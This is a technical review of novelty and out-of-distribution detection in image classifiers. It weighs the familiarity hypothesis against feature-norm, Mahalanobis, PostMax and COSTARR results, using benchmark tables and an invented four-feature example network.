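In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz, Günther and Boult found that novel images generally had larger norms than known ones in large modern networks trained on ImageNet. This is the opposite of the pattern in small networks, where Günther and Boult, with Dhamija, had reported smaller norms for novel inputs in 2018.

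Their main illustration uses ViT-H, a large transformer. They compared 20 known images of one class with 100 novel images that the network had wrongly assigned to that class, 20 from each of five other collections. The norm averaged 3.48 for the known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the five novel groups. Much of the extra activity was in features that the known images barely activated.

Cruz and colleagues also report the average logit divided by the norm, which was 2.64 for the known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the novel groups. Multiplying these by the matching average norms gives rough estimates of the original logits, about 9.2 for the known images and between 8.2 and 10.0 for the novel ones, so the max logit would barely separate them. Cruz and colleagues attribute the novel images' high logits to many strong, unrelated activations adding up.

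In the invented network, the detector accepted the cat because it had fur and a face like a dog's. Cruz and colleagues describe a different cause of missed novelties, in which an image can reach a high logit without closely resembling the class if enough features each add a little.

Their method, PostMax, divides the max logit by the feature norm, then converts the result to a probability using a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The conversion keeps the images in the same order, so the improvement in AUROC comes from the division. With Hiera-H, another large transformer, PostMax raised the AUROC from 0.88 for the max logit to 0.96 when the novel images were plants from iNaturalist. On NINCO, a set of 5,879 images whose makers checked each one to make sure it contained no ImageNet classes, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

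Sun and Li, working with Chuan Guo, also found in 2021 that out-of-distribution images can produce abnormally high activations in some features. Their method, ReAct, caps activations at a threshold before the network computes its logits. This can lower an unfamiliar image's logit if the high activations have positive weights, but it has no effect on the logit if those weights are zero.

To explain why large networks behave differently, Cruz and colleagues suggest that unrelated features are less likely to combine into a strong response when there are few classes. They add that the theorems of Park and colleagues rest on assumptions that may not hold for larger networks or more classes. Neither point is established. The ViT-H example differs from the CIFAR experiments in the number of classes, type of network, training method and novel images, any of which could have changed the norms.

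Training on ImageNet photographs does not by itself reverse the pattern. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on subsets of ImageNet, novel images still had smaller norms on average. PostMax improved on the ordinary scores in these networks, even though dividing by a smaller norm raises the scores of novel images and Cruz and colleagues themselves propose multiplying by the norm in such cases. The largest gain was 8.3 percentage points, for a network with an extra output for unknown images.

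This is possible because dividing the logit ℓₖ by ‖z‖ leaves ‖wₖ‖ cos αₖ, which depends on the direction of the features but not on their length. In the original four-feature example, the cactus has a norm of 0.71 and the dog has a norm of 4.24. Dividing their max logits by these norms gives 0.35 for the cactus and 1.41 for the dog, so the cactus still looks novel. PostMax works whenever the features of novel images point further away from the class weights than those of known images do, regardless of which images have larger norms.

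### Adding a feature that the logits ignore

Suppose the invented network has a fifth feature with a weight of zero for both dog and train. The cactus and the cat activate it at 6, and the dogs don't activate it at all. The table compares the max logit with two measures that use the fifth feature. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between an image's features and those of the average dog, assumed to be 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0.

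| Image | Activations | Norm | Max logit | Max logit ÷ norm | Cosine with average dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 4.24 | 6 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Cactus | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 6 | 6.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Cat | 3, 2, 0, 0, 6 | 7.00 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Half-hidden dog | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.95 |

The cactus now has a larger norm than the dog, but its max logit is still 0.25, so the detector still flags it. An input can therefore have a large norm and also a low max logit because it lacks familiar features.

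The cat's max logit is still 5, so the max logit detector still accepts it. But the cat's features now differ clearly from a dog's, and their cosine with the average dog falls from 0.98 to 0.51. Dividing the max logit by the feature norm corrects both of the detector's original mistakes, because any threshold between 0.71 and 1.34 flags the cat and accepts the half-hidden dog.

That success depends on the fifth feature. Without it, the cat's ratio is 1.39, which is higher than the half-hidden dog's 1.34, so no threshold can classify both correctly. Training on the dog and train classes does not ensure that a useful fifth feature will exist or that cats will activate it.

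### The attenuation hypothesis

The attenuated features that Rabinowitz and colleagues describe could play this role in real networks. According to their attenuation hypothesis, the small weights that discard signs of novelty also help the network tell known classes apart, so a detector should use the features both before and after the weights are applied.

In Hiera-H, they found that every feature has a substantial weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for at least one other. On average, the weights are closer to zero than to their maximum. The invented fifth feature is different because no class uses it. In a real network, a strongly activated feature usually also supports some other class, and the image gets a high logit for that class if its remaining features fit.

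Their detector, COSTARR, starts from the class *m* with the highest logit. It multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, which gives a vector called the Hadamard product:

Hₘ = (w₁ₘz₁, w₂ₘz₂, …)

The entries of this vector are the contributions that Dietterich and Guyer analysed. Instead of adding them up, COSTARR keeps them separate and joins them to the original features in one long vector, Cₘ = (z, Hₘ). It then compares this vector with its average over correctly classified training images of the class, μₘ:

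S(x) = λₘ × ½ (1 + cos(Cₘ, μₘ))

Here λₘ is the max logit, rescaled between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest logits from the training images. A high *S* means the image looks known. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret *S* as an estimate of the probability that the image belongs to a known class and that the network has named the right one. This requires treating the rescaled logit as a probability, which is only an approximation.

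If logits in the invented network range from 0 to 6, the fifth feature lowers the cat's score from 0.83 to 0.68. The half-hidden dog scores only 0.24, because its low logit still lowers its score. COSTARR therefore adds a check for unusual activity but still depends on familiar features.

The difference is larger for the ImageNet class that Rabinowitz and colleagues use as their example. The novel images' average logit was only 9% below that of the known images, but their average COSTARR score was 43% lower (0.369 against 0.647). Since the logits were nearly equal, most of the drop in the score must come from the comparison with the class average.

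COSTARR also did better in broader tests on five networks. With NINCO as the novel data, its AUROC on Hiera-H was 0.907, compared with 0.786 for the max logit and 0.872 for PostMax. On ResNet-50, the oldest of the five, COSTARR scored 0.816, the max logit 0.729 and PostMax 0.722, so dividing by the norm doesn't always help. COSTARR's smallest gain over PostMax was on ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network, where the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.875. Some of the other test collections contain images of known classes, so NINCO gives a cleaner comparison.

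Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the score with some parts removed to find out which ones matter. The table shows the results on NINCO. The measure resembles the AUROC but also requires the network to classify known images correctly.

| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Hadamard product only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
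| Original features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

On ResNet-50, the method needs the original features, and the Hadamard product alone does very badly. On Hiera-H, the Hadamard product alone reaches 0.807, and the full method adds only 0.005. Most of the improvement over the max logit on Hiera-H therefore comes from comparing the pattern of contributions with the class average instead of summing the contributions. Recovering the information that small weights suppress seems to matter much less there than it should under the attenuation hypothesis. However, the reduced versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so these effects can't be cleanly separated using the table.

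We can't tell from a low COSTARR score what is wrong with an image either. The cosine falls when an image activates unexpected features, as the cat does, or when an expected feature is missing. A dog with its snout hidden and activations of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has a cosine of 0.71 with the average dog. COSTARR's results show that the features contain useful information that the max logit leaves out, but some of that information may be about missing familiar features.

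### Which part of the hypothesis needs small norms?

The central claim of the familiarity hypothesis, which concerns the max logit, requires only that novel images weakly activate the features that support the known classes. Norms need not be small, because other features can be strongly active as long as their weights are small enough that their contributions add up to little. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept this description of logit-based detectors and offer their attenuation hypothesis as an explanation.

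If novel images activated the whole network weakly and gathered near the centre of the feature space, their feature norms would be small. This picture fits the CIFAR experiments and the ResNet-50 networks trained on parts of ImageNet, but not the large networks that Cruz and colleagues examined. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern even within a single network, because some known classes have smaller norms than the novel images and others have larger ones. A detector that treats either small or large norms as a sign of novelty therefore has to be tested on each network it is used with.

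The ViT-H example also raises a problem independent of the norm. If unrelated activations can add up to a normal logit, then some missed novelties have little to do with shared familiar features, and the hypothesis does not fully explain the detector's errors. Dietterich and Guyer's decomposition could test this, but their PASCAL experiment used a network with only eight known classes. Applying the decomposition to the confident mistakes of a network such as ViT-H would show whether the high logits come from a few strong object features, as for the cat, or from hundreds of small contributions.

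## Does the hypothesis predict which detection scores work best?

The hypothesis has correctly predicted one ranking. Dietterich and Guyer reasoned that if novel classes stand out mainly because familiar features are missing, the max logit should detect them better than the Mahalanobis score. This was true on all five of their datasets, but distance-based scores have done better on some networks in later studies.

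### How the max logit became the standard

Before 2021, papers on open-set recognition usually compared new methods with an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability. On TinyImageNet, a test with 20 known and 180 novel classes, most quoted an AUROC of 0.577 for this baseline. Vaze and colleagues traced the figure to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Their simplest network, after 100 passes, reached 0.689 with the softmax and 0.696 with the max logit.

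They then trained for longer, distorted the training images more strongly, and added label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme. The max logit's AUROC rose to 0.830, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%. When they trained ARPL + CS, the leading specialised method, with the same care, its average AUROC over six datasets was within 0.0003 of the max logit's.

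Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Across many types of network with ImageNet as the known data, the correlation was 0.88 for novel classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues explain this link through calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. More accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so they should be less confident about images they cannot classify, including novel ones. The familiarity hypothesis suggests a more specific reason. If a network's features respond reliably to known objects, a weak response is stronger evidence that no known object is there.

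Accuracy is still an imperfect guide to novelty detection. In the TinyImageNet experiments, label smoothing raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.830 while accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 84.2%. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate training methods detected novelty better on small datasets but worse on large ones, although they compared only four methods on each. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe a larger comparison of 56 ResNet-50 networks by Krumpl and colleagues. In that comparison, the average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation.

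### Class-specific weights against one shared metric

Dietterich and Guyer base their prediction on how the two scores weight features. The max logit has separate weights for each class, so a feature that is irrelevant to dogs barely affects the dog logit. The Mahalanobis score uses a single matrix *C* for all classes, so a feature's weight depends on how much it varies in the training data, regardless of which class it helps identify.

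Suppose a feature has a variance of 0.25 among dogs and 7.75 among trains, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. The shared variance is 4, so a deviation of 2 in a dog photograph adds only 1 to the score. It would add 16 if the score used the dogs' own variance. If the useful evidence lies in missing class features, a score that ignores which features matter to which class will dilute that evidence with irrelevant variation.

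Multiplying out the Mahalanobis formula shows more precisely where the two scores differ:

A(x) = zᵀC⁻¹z − 2 maxₖ bₖ(x), where bₖ(x) = μₖᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

Like a logit, bₖ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and its weights C⁻¹μₖ are specific to class *k*. The Mahalanobis score therefore contains a class-specific measure of familiarity. It differs from the max logit because of its other term, zᵀC⁻¹z, which is the same for every class and grows with the overall size of the feature vector.

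In the invented four-feature network, suppose the average dog has activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and the average train has 0, 0, 3 and 3. If *C* is the identity matrix, the score is ordinary squared distance. An image that activates nothing is at a distance of 18 from both averages. An unusually clear dog with activations of 6, 6, 0 and 0 also scores 18, because its activations are as far above the average dog's as the empty image's are below them. The max logit is 0 for the empty image and 12 for the clear dog.

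The extra term can therefore help or hurt detection. If novel images have short feature vectors, as in the small CIFAR networks, the term is usually smaller for them, which makes them look more familiar. If novel images cause strong, unusual activity, the term makes them look more novel.

### The test on five datasets

Dietterich and Guyer compared four scores on each network, using DenseNets for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-34 for the rest. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five random splits into known and novel classes, except on ImageNet, where there was one run per split.

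| Known data | Known / novel classes | Max logit | Max softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet (easy) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.8181 | 0.7854 | 0.8147 | 0.6347 |
| ImageNet (hard) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.7317 | 0.7183 | 0.7327 | 0.5150 |

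The max logit beat the Mahalanobis score by 0.18 to 0.36. It beat the softmax by at most 0.033, and DICE beat the max logit by 0.001 on the hard ImageNet split. Results on the smaller datasets varied by about 0.03 from split to split, so the order of these three logit-based scores is uncertain, though all three clearly beat Mahalanobis. Adding 80 classes to the CIFAR-100 training data raised the Mahalanobis result only to 0.588.

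The result agrees with the prediction but does not establish the cause. A distance score would also perform poorly if the feature vectors of novel images were short for some reason unrelated to missing object parts, such as poor image quality.

A further problem is that the novel images used for the ImageNet rows may contain objects from the known classes. Vaze and colleagues took the novel classes from a larger version of ImageNet that arranges its classes in a tree. They ranked the candidates by total distance in the tree to all 1,000 known classes, then put the closest in the hard split and the most distant in the easy one. But two labels can apply to the same object, and a photograph can show more than its label names. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that test sets of supposedly novel images for ImageNet often contain known objects. When a detector accepts a known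 object in such an image, the test wrongly counts a missed novelty.

A rough calculation suggests that even a large overlap would not explain the max logit's lead. If, for illustration, 40% of the "novel" images scored like ordinary known images, those images would score as more novel than a random known image only half the time. The measured AUROC would then be 0.6 times the true value plus 0.2. On the hard split, this gives true values of about 0.89 for the max logit and 0.53 for Mahalanobis, a wider gap than the measured one.

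The assumption cannot be exactly right for both splits, because under it the measured AUROC could not exceed 0.80, and the max logit reached 0.818 on the easy split. Either that split overlaps less, or some of its overlapping images look more novel than ordinary known images. The max logit and Mahalanobis rank in the same order on the three smaller tests, which don't use these splits.

Dietterich and Guyer also argue that several more elaborate detectors measure familiarity:

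- ODIN changes an image slightly to raise its largest softmax probability, on the assumption that this works better for known images. Dietterich and Guyer did not see such a difference in their experiments, and the resulting score is still a softmax probability.
- Generalized ODIN divides a learned class score hₖ(z) by a learned scaling factor g(z). In their experience the class score worked best by itself, and they regard it as a more flexible logit.
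- ARPL, short for adversarial reciprocal points learning, pushes the features of each known class away from a learned point that represents everything outside that class. ARPL + CS also trains against generated images whose features lie near the centre of the feature space. Both steps move known images away from the region where novel ones tend to fall.

These interpretations rest on how the methods work. Dietterich and Guyer did not run the blurring analysis on any of them, so we don't know how much of each score comes from missing features.

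### How much does the size of the logits matter?

The max logit keeps the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Wang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, using both scores and a third called energy, log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), a smoothed version of the max logit. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers with ordinary training, except where it mentions Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. The first four rows use ResNet-18 and the last three use ResNet-50.

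| Test | Max softmax | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against six other datasets | 0.9341 | 0.9438 | 0.9453 |
| Four small open-set tests | 0.8890 | 0.9032 | 0.9034 |
| Six other datasets, with Mixup | 0.8782 | 0.8657 | 0.8348 |
| Four small open-set tests, with Mixup | 0.8911 | 0.9065 | 0.9059 |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes | 0.8016 | 0.8028 | 0.7976 |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes | 0.7501 | 0.7505 | 0.7496 |
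| ImageNet against artistic versions of known classes | 0.8053 | 0.8671 | 0.8704 |

Wang and colleagues recommend magnitude-sensitive scores, which have the best averages overall. But on the ImageNet splits, the max logit and the softmax are nearly tied. Dietterich and Guyer had found that the max logit led by 0.033 on the easy split with ResNet-34, so the benefit depends on the network. Mixup also reversed the order on the six other datasets, though not on the open-set tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that mixup lowers the largest activations by dividing confidence between two classes.

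The biggest advantage, 0.06, is in the last row, where the images show only known classes, in artistic styles. A drawing of a dog may lack the fur texture that the network learned from photographs, so the dog logit falls even though the class is familiar. This is consistent with a score that responds to missing familiar features. In open-set recognition, the same response would cause false alarms.

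Wang and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis score, but their measurements inside the network may help explain why its performance depends on the choice of test. In a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, the largest activations for known and novel CIFAR-10 classes were similar in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Images of house numbers from another dataset produced very different activations in the early layers, but the difference shrank in later layers. A distance score that includes early layers can therefore detect a change of dataset that has partly disappeared by the time the network computes its logits. Including those layers helps little with new classes photographed in the same way.

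### Networks on which distance works

Pretrained transformers were an early exception. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the best method at the time for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from known CIFAR-100 data was an ensemble of vision transformers. Its developers pretrained the networks on other data, adapted them to CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, so telling them apart is harder than telling objects from house numbers.

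Such networks may already have features for the "novel" classes. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer did not follow their trend between accuracy and AUROC, and they compared this with similar findings in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). They note that their transformer's pretraining had included categories from the novel splits. The encoder can then have been trained on a class that the final layer was not trained on. The distance score can use the encoder's features for that class even if the known-class logits give them little weight.

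Rescaling feature vectors can also improve the Mahalanobis score without new features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the original score was unstable at the scale of ImageNet, and they credit the normalisation in *Mahalanobis++* with solving much of the problem. The expanded formula suggests why normalisation helps. If every feature vector has length 1 and *C* is the identity matrix, the term zᵀC⁻¹z equals 1 for every image, so only the class-specific part can separate known images from novel ones. With a realistic *C*, the term still varies but no longer depends on the vector's original length. The normalised score is therefore closer to a max logit based on direction, and its success alone does not show that distance detects new patterns.

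Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a rule to predict which scores will work. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four image datasets and grouped the unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unfamiliar data were close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the feature space became more competitive as that distance grew. This matches Dietterich and Guyer's expectation for novel classes that resemble known ones.

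On the transformers, the best groups of detectors consisted mainly of scores that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main directions of variation in the training data. These scores partly measure activity that known images rarely cause, which the max logit can miss.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to gather each class tightly around its average and to align those averages with the class weights. Scores based on class averages and boundaries did better when collapse was stronger. They built a rule that uses eight measurements of collapse to recommend detectors for a new network without any unfamiliar data. They fitted the rule on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The average gap between the recommended detector and the best available one was 55% to 80%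 smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score. Their performance measure also counts misclassified known images, so it may rank detectors differently than AUROC would.

The clearest reversal comes from *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026). Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran used an electronic nose with 14 sensor channels to identify root diseases in germinating acorns. They left out one of five pathogens at a time and trained a small network, with five features in its last hidden layer, on the other four and an uninfected control. The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.971 on this network, compared with 0.567 for softmax and 0.380 for energy.

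These averages combine very different results. For *Fusarium*, energy had an AUROC of 0.962, close to Mahalanobis at 0.984. For *Cylindrocarpon*, energy had an AUROC of 0.006 and Mahalanobis 0.998. An AUROC of 0.006 means that the unknown samples almost always had higher energy, and so generally larger logits, than the known ones. Siwek and colleagues did not test the max logit, but it would probably have failed too, because with five classes it is never more than log 5, or about 1.6, below energy. The unknown odour may have landed beyond a known class in feature space, as the unusually clear dog did. A distance score wrongly flags that dog as novel, but correctly flags the unknown odour.

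This result rests on 1,980 readings from a small number of cultures, and Siwek and colleagues could not ensure that training and test readings came from different cultures. Mahalanobis beat the softmax for all five pathogens, but none of the comparisons they tested was statistically significant after correction. With only five pathogens, a two-sided test of the kind they used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one score is better for all five.

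The order reversed again on a second dataset. It contains measurements of six gases over 36 months, during which the sensors' responses drifted. When Siwek and colleagues tested on periods left out of training, Mahalanobis scored 0.628 and the softmax scored 0.680. They suggest that drift may have moved known samples away from the class averages, although they did not isolate this effect. If so, the distance correctly reflected a change in the sensors rather than in the gases.

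### Do the exceptions refute the hypothesis?

The image results cast doubt on whether a general ranking of scores follows from the hypothesis, but they do not refute the hypothesis itself. It explains why the max logit succeeds when it does, and that explanation can still hold when a different score does better on the same network.

That inference also requires that features with little weight for the known classes contain little usable information about novelty. This was plausible for networks that had learned only six or ten classes, but it is less so for a transformer whose pretraining covered the supposedly novel categories, or for the large networks on which COSTARR improved on the max logit by comparing whole patterns of features.

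The same argument also makes the original test weaker evidence. If Mahalanobis could work best without refuting the hypothesis, because this extra assumption failed, then finding that the max logit works best supports only the hypothesis and the assumption together. The blurring experiment is better evidence because it tests where the drop in the logit comes from.

The acorn results are a different kind of exception. For some pathogens the logits did not fall at all, so a logit-based score had no loss of familiarity to detect. This shows that training a classifier on known classes does not guarantee low logits for novel ones. It is not a direct counterexample to Dietterich and Guyer's claim, which concerns image classifiers, because the acorn network was tiny, used gas readings and had features that could be negative.

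## What happens when a novel input shares familiar features?

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a detector will miss a novel input whenever the input activates enough features of a known class. Detectors have missed many such inputs in tests on closely related species and on familiar backgrounds. Researchers have rarely tested images that contain both a known and a novel object, although these would test the hypothesis best.

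The other cases are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because they can often be explained by the difficulty any detector has in separating two things that look alike. Mistaking a cat for a dog, for example, fits either explanation. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss something obviously new as long as familiar features are present. Similarity alone would not explain why a detector misses an elephant because a dog is standing next to it.

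### Close relatives of known classes

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) measured how detection changes as novel classes become more closely related to known ones. The study used iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. Some networks learned 745 bird species, and others learned 1,501 insect species. The remaining species served as novel classes.

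The novel species were sorted by the number of steps up the biological classification to a group shared with the nearest known species. A novel bird one step away belongs to the same genus as a known bird, and one four steps away has only being a bird in common with it. Species five or six steps away are animals other than birds, and those seven steps away are plants and fungi. The networks, all ResNet-50s, started from random weights. Pretraining on ImageNet could have spoiled the test because 269 of its classes are wild animals that may overlap with the novel species.

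Detection was hardest at one step and generally improved with distance. For a single network at one step, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse such novel classes with similar known ones at high confidence. The network also identified the known bird species correctly only 67.4% of the time, so some of the overlap in scores may come from known birds with low logits.

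The table gives the AUROC at one step for groups of five networks. Ensemble disagreement measures how much the five networks' predicted probabilities differ. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training image, after rescaling all feature vectors to the same length.

| Score | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.670 | 0.746 |
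| Nearest neighbour | 0.641 | 0.726 |

The max logit performed best up to six steps, and ensemble disagreement performed best at seven. The nearest-neighbour score performed worst at both ends of the range. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's expectation that class-specific evidence works better than a general distance, at least for close relatives. But all three scores performed poorly at one step, which would happen if similar species were hard to tell apart.

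Plants and fungi, at seven steps, are the most distant relatives of birds and insects, yet the detectors flagged them less reliably than the animals at six steps. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, which may make them familiar to the network. If so, detection depends on which features the network has seen, regardless of biological distance. They did not test this explanation, for example by removing the plants from the training images.

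One experiment was designed to weaken the features that related species share. During training, extra classifiers tried to predict each bird's genus, family and order from the encoder's features, and the encoder was trained to make those predictions fail. This raised the one-step AUROC of a single network from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, with almost no change in accuracy, but detection of more distant classes got worse.

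The opposite training, which rewarded the encoder for making the broader groups predictable, raised the AUROC almost as much, to 0.693 for birds and 0.766 for insects. The first method moved novel birds away from their closest known relatives in feature space, and the second moved them closer. Since both helped, removing shared features can't fully explain the improvement, so the first result alone doesn't show that shared features cause the familiarity trap.

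Networks that learned to name species were better at detecting new genera, families and orders than networks that learned only those broader categories. Telling species apart requires more specific features, and a novel bird is less likely to activate all of a known species' features. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's advice to learn features that novel objects don't activate, although the species labels also made the networks more accurate.

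Some novel classes in Dietterich and Guyer's PASCAL experiment were also close relatives of known ones. The known classes included dogs, bicycles and trains, and the novel classes included cats, motorbikes and buses. The experiment's feature analysis is better evidence for the hypothesis than a low AUROC, because it links missed novelties to features of known objects. But the analysis pools all seven novel classes, so it doesn't show whether the cats and motorbikes caused most of the errors. Repeating the analysis on one-step and four-step birds would show whether positive presence features account for the familiarity trap.

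### Varying how much novel images share with known ones

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents two comparisons as support for the hypothesis. In the first, the known classes are the ten handwritten digits of MNIST. The novel images are letters and symbols from Omniglot, MNIST digits with random noise added, or noise alone. Li and colleagues argue that the handwritten characters should be the hardest to reject because they share the most with digits.

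In the second comparison, the known classes come from CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. The novel images come from ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, and must be shrunk or cropped to the same size. Shrinking a photograph keeps its overall structure, whereas cropping usually leaves only a fragment, so the shrunken images should look more familiar than the cropped ones.

The table gives macro F1 scores, which average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) over the known classes and one "unknown" class. The scores therefore also reflect how well the network classifies known images. Li and colleagues propose DCTAU, which, like ConOSR, trains the encoder to group images of the same class together and push other images away.

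| Known data | Novel images | Softmax | ConOSR | DCTAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 0.595 | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | Digits with noise | 0.641 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| MNIST | Noise only | 0.829 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, shrunk | 0.653 | 0.843 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, cropped | 0.639 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 0.647 | 0.881 | 0.945 |
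| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 0.642 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

The handwritten characters were the hardest for all three methods, as expected. The shrunken images were harder than the crops for ConOSR and DCTAU but slightly easier for the ordinary softmax detector. This exception matters because the softmax detector is closest of the three to the "standard model" that the hypothesis was meant to explain.

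The noisy digits are also hard to fit into this account. They contain familiar objects, so a detector that relies on familiar features might be expected to accept them. The softmax was much worse at rejecting them than at rejecting pure noise, but DCTAU scored 0.993 on both. Li and colleagues argue that noise blurs the meaningful content of the digits. It may have weakened the digit features, but they did not measure the activations. Cropping and shrinking also change an image's sharpness and texture, not only its structure. The experiments therefore show that some kinds of novel images are harder to reject than others, but not that shared features are the reason.

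DCTAU trains on artificial novel classes, which it creates by blending an image from one known class with the average of images from the others. In tests on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.911 when the artificial classes were photographs of house numbers and 0.851 when they were random noise. Training on images that share features with known classes therefore worked best, presumably because these are the images a detector would otherwise accept as known.

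### A known and a novel object in one image

A novelty detector based on the max logit can miss an unfamiliar elephant next to a familiar dog, because the dog alone can give one class a high logit.

Many networks compute their final features by averaging over all positions in the image, which makes it possible to work out the effect. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *BackMix*, split this average into two parts:

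z = λ z₁ + (1 − λ) z₂

Here *z₁* is the average feature vector over one region of the image, *z₂* is the average over the rest, and λ is the share of the image that the first region covers. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the features, it splits in the same way:

ℓₖ = λ ℓₖ(region 1) + (1 − λ) ℓₖ(region 2)

Suppose the dog in the invented four-feature network fills half the picture and the other half activates nothing. The dog's half must then have a dog logit of 12 to give the whole image its logit of 6. If a cactus with a dog logit of 0.5 fills the empty half, the logit of the whole image becomes 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25. The cactus alone looked highly novel, but adding it next to the dog makes the image look slightly more familiar.

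The detector flags the image as novel only if the dog takes up much less space. If the dog covers a fifth of the picture and the cactus covers the rest, the logit is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.8, just below the threshold of 3. But the detector would also flag a dog of that size in an empty scene, where the logit would be only 2.4. It flags the image because the dog is small, and the cactus makes a flag less likely by raising the logit.

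In real networks, however, the features at one position also depend on what surrounds it, so a novel object might occasionally suppress the dog features, as the patches did in Hesse and colleagues' experiments. Finding out how often this happens requires measurements on real scenes.

Dietterich and Guyer did not make those measurements. They removed every PASCAL photograph with more than one object, and ignored the "person" and "chair" classes because these often appear alongside others. Many benchmarks exclude mixed scenes by definition. According to both *In or Out?* and *YolOOD* (2022), an image counts as out-of-distribution only if it contains no known object. Under this definition, a detector trained to recognize dogs but not elephants makes no mistake when it accepts a picture of both. That makes sense if the task is to find known objects, but not if the system is supposed to detect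 the elephant.

Some detectors for images with several labels could make the problem worse. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) proposes a score called JointEnergy, which combines the evidence for all known labels and treats several strong labels as a sign of a familiar image. In a busy street scene, the evidence for cars, bicycles and pedestrians could then make the image look familiar even if it also contained a novel object.

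*In or Out?* provides some indirect evidence, because it examines known objects that ended up in test sets of supposedly novel images. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is a novel class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image as familiar. A ResNet-50, which was worse at recognising known objects, classified the image as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector flagged the image as novel.

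Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each test set by hand and found known objects in 57% of those from Species and 59.5% of those from Places. They then compared detection with and without these images, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Removing the images with known objects from Species lowered the share of test images accepted as known by 25.6 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. The reductions on Places were 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

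For one strong detector, more than 85% of the accepted Species images contained known objects, compared with 57% of all Species images, so the detector accepted images with known objects at more than four times the rate of the others. However, many of these images showed species that belong to a known class, such as fungi in the ImageNet class "mushroom". Accepting those images is correct and is not evidence about mixed scenes. The large drop for the Mahalanobis score also suggests that distance-based detectors respond similarly to known objects.

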